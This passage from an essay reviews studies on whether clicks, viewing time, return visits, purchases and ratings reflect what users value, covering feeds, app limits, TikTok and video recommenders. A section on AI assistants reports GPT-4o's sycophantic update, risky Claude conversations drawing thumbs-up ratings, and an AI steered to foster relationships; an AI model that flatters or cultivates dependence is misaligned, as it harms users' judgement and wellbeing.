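| Would use the service again (7-point scale) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People also said they would pay about 19% more per month for the service that followed their ideals, but they did not actually have to pay.

The main weakness is that everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they had chosen not to. In a real feed, people get nothing from an article they don't open. Suppose that a score of 1 means no benefit, and that people who chose to read an article felt the same about it as everyone else. The average benefit, measured by how much better off people felt, is then almost equal, at 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 for the ideal article and 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14 for the other. For time well spent, the ideal article has the lower average, 1.30 compared with 1.49. Anwar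 and colleagues' model of temptation predicts this kind of problem, because a worthy recommendation does no good if the user turns it down.

The experiment is also less of a test of behaviour than it seems, because Khambatta and colleagues trained both models to predict answers to a question and so compared two kinds of stated preference. The recommendations based on what people actually wanted still beat random ones on every measure, including whether people felt better off. A feed based on what people are drawn to may be second best, but it can be much better than one that ignores their interests.

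### Choices with something at stake

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) looked at whether people would restrict their own phone use, which takes more commitment than telling a researcher that they would ideally read about pensions. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers let a random group set daily time limits for each app. When people reached a limit, they usually couldn't override it at once, and any change took effect the next day.

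Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks of the experiment. Over 12 weeks, the group used the six kinds of app for 22 fewer minutes a day, a 16% reduction. People gave up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits. Hanna's noon rule against midnight videos would be a typical example of such a limit.

A second random group could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes less a day over the next three weeks, about a third of the original reduction, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that, about a fifth. This is evidence of habit, so part of the use that a log records today results from what people did weeks ago.

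Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model that includes the way using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow. They estimate that removing self-control problems would eventually reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. On that estimate, about two-thirds of the time people spend on these apps is time they would have chosen in advance. Participants who had limits or payments reported that their screen time was closer to their ideal. The payments improved people's reported concentration, but the changes in happiness, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant.

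The participants had volunteered, the surveys encouraged them to set limits that matched their ideal screen time, and the experiment began early in the coronavirus pandemic. The 31% estimate also depends on assumptions about how fast habits fade. A bigger drawback for a recommender is that the experiment measured use of whole apps, so it can't show which videos made up the unwanted 31%.

People can also use a platform without any lapse of self-control and still wish it didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students then considered two other cases. In one, the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to deactivate. In the other, a single decision would deactivate everyone's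 account, including their own. The researchers told students that their answers could affect real payments.

| Average payment needed | 371 TikTok users | 235 Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| To quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| To quit when others have been asked to as well | $39 | $37 |
| For everyone to quit together | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative figures mean that the average user would have paid to switch the platform off for everyone. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to do so. The most common reason students gave for still using the platforms was fear of missing out. The same method gave a clearly positive value for map apps, which suggests that the result isn't just a product of the questions or a general dislike of technology.

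The share of users who feel trapped is uncertain. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and people who value a platform highly may have been more likely to refuse. The switch-off would happen only if two-thirds of the students at a university joined. That never happened, and students asked about Instagram had put the chance at only 45%. When the researchers asked whether people would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. The TikTok figure is far below the 60% who were willing to pay for a switch-off on their campus.

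Suppose a student opens TikTok every day. Her visits are good evidence that she wants to use it while her friends do, but they can't show whether she is glad that they all use it. A better ranking formula wouldn't reveal this either, because the app never lets her choose whether the whole group uses it.

### Videos that people sit through

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, use "tolerance" to mean carrying on with something after realising that it isn't interesting. They ran two surveys of users of a Chinese website for software developers, with 5,556 valid responses to the first and 2,879 to the second. Of the respondents, 59% said they felt frustrated or that they had wasted time when this happened, and 70% said they would eventually leave a platform where it kept happening.

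Some of the questions were leading. One asked whether clicking on a product without buying it or putting it in the basket implies that a person isn't truly interested, and 90% agreed. But people may click on a product they can't afford because they enjoy looking at it.

The team then changed how a large Chinese video service learned from clicks. Previously, the service had counted every click in a video's favour. Under the new rule, a click counted fully only if the person watched a larger share of the video than they usually did. Two groups of 80,000 users got recommendations from a system that treated shorter views as rejections, and two more groups got them from a system that gave those views partial credit. Each test lasted seven days.

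The proportion of people who came back the next day rose in all four groups, by an average of 0.15% to 0.67%. Viewing time fell by 1.2% to 1.8% in three of them and barely changed in the fourth. The daily results for return visits ranged from a fall of 1.82% to a rise of 2.70%, but 21 of the 28 were positive. Return visits therefore probably increased slightly, though the size of the increase is unclear.

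People watched less and returned more, as we would expect if the old system had been keeping them in front of videos they didn't want. But Zou and colleagues didn't ask them whether they were more satisfied. Their rule is also crude, because anyone whose viewing varies will watch some videos for less than their own average, even if they enjoy every one. For example, a cook might leave a recipe video satisfied after 20 seconds because they only needed the oven temperature.

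### When behaviour and answers agree

The Chinese video app Kuaishou asks some viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with those they called unsatisfying. The company then trained its ranking system on both these answers and behaviour, and tested it for seven days in two parts of the app.

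| Change compared with the existing system | First part of the app | Second part of the app |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Likes | +0.50% | +0.24% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |

Meta's survey-based model for Facebook Reels likewise raised both survey ratings and engagement. These results suggest that companies can sometimes give people what they value without losing engagement.

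Part of the agreement may come from when Kuaishou asks. The question appears while the video is still playing, so the answer and the viewing can reflect the same mood. Hanna might honestly say at midnight that a prank video satisfied her, and the next morning regret the hour she spent watching. The app also asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, which leaves out the videos people reject at once. Kuaishou shows the question on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of those questions get a response, so a million views produce fewer than 100 answers.

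*SwitchTube* (2026) describes a field experiment with an alternative YouTube app that had one mode built around search and another around recommendations. People rated the search mode higher for satisfaction, control and fit with their goals. They also spent somewhat longer in it, a median of 145 minutes compared with 117 in the recommendation mode. A company that chose between the two by viewing time would therefore have picked the one people preferred. People were even more satisfied when they could switch between the modes, so they wanted recommendations some of the time.

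### Ratings and return visits for AI assistants

Users give assistants explicit feedback by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but these ratings can mislead as badly as clicks. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI uses these ratings in training, and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

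*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in feedback on Claude. The researchers classified conversations by whether the assistant might weaken a person's judgement or control over their life. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a safer reply, so the ratings don't show that people liked the risky parts. The classification also reflects the researchers' own view of what is good for users, who might disagree.

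Return visits to an assistant may also be hard to interpret because the assistant could have partly created the wish to return. In a randomised study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), some people talked repeatedly to an AI that the researchers had adjusted to seek a relationship. Afterwards, their intention to seek AI companionship was 5.83 percentage points higher than that of people whose AI avoided a relationship. A single session had no detectable effect a month later. The wish to return doesn't show whether the conversations did people any good.

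### The signals side by side

The table combines these results with some from earlier experiments. The evidence on purchases is the thinnest, because none of the experiments above tracked what people bought and later asked whether they were glad they had bought it.

| Signal | Where it misleads | Where it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Click | People chose the article that attracted them more often, but felt better off after the one they ideally wanted. | Articles that attracted people still did better than random ones on every measure used by Khambatta and colleagues. |
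| Viewing time | Self-control problems may account for 31% of the time people spend on tempting apps. | Kuaishou's viewers engaged more with videos they called satisfying. |
| Return visit | People come back out of habit, or because their friends are there. | Students who used map apps were also glad that the apps existed. |
| Purchase | A purchase may have met the need, as with a cot, or the buyer may know too little about the product. | Experienced credit card holders avoided most of the fees that new ones paid. |
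| Rating | People may reward flattery, or rate a video in the same mood that made them watch it. | Ratings of political tweets picked up dissatisfaction that time on Twitter had hidden. |
| Instruction | The person may have forgotten it, or may have described who they would like to be. | Most people who set limits on their phones kept them for weeks. |

Almost every signal works better for some comparisons than for others. Clicks can distinguish Hanna's interests from randomly chosen topics, but they are less useful for choosing between two things that both tempt her. An instruction is most reliable when the person can see its effects and change it. People could do both with the phone limits and with the written film requests in the CTRL-Rec experiment, though Letterboxd users tried those requests for only eight minutes.

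### Whether a survey answer should be the standard

Most of these studies judge people's behaviour against their answers to questions. Li and colleagues call explicit evaluations the "most direct and faithful" expression of satisfaction. There is a good case for this approach, because questions can cover regret, which leaves no trace in a viewing log, and things the person never had a chance to click. A company that checks its measures of behaviour only against other behaviour may also never discover an error common to both.

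But people's survey answers can also conflict with each other. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, people reported enjoying one article more but feeling better off after reading the other. A company that followed surveys would still have to choose between enjoyment and benefit. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) adds that people often can't explain their preferences, because they know what they decided but not how. This is a stronger objection to asking people why they like something than to asking whether they liked it. The paper recommends using stated preferences alongside other evidence.

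A better reply from people who trust behaviour is that some of the most convincing evidence against engagement is itself behaviour. People locked themselves out of their apps and gave up money to be able to do it. On this view, researchers should compare hasty choices with careful ones, rather than what people do with what they say. A survey answer is then a substitute for a careful choice, and it deserves trust only if people would act on it when something was at stake. The Australian DVD customers give some reason to doubt that they would, because they put off watching their worthy films.

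A company could test this reply by giving people a month with a feed based on engagement and a month with one based on survey answers, then asking which they want to keep. The choice could take effect a week later, so that nobody would be choosing with a tempting video on the screen. If most people kept the survey-based feed, defenders of engagement data and defenders of surveys would both have reason to prefer it. If most chose the engagement-based feed, defenders of surveys could no longer blame a momentary impulse and would have to consider that the survey answers had been aspirational.

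Even a careful choice has limits as a standard. A student who calmly decided to keep TikTok might still be in the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, because the test would let her choose only for herself. A company also couldn't run a two-month trial for each video, so it would still need surveys or behaviour to rank them. But it could use the trial to choose its survey question. Bakhshi and colleagues looked for the question that best predicted whether people would come back the next day. A company could instead look for the one that best predicts which feed people keep after trying both.
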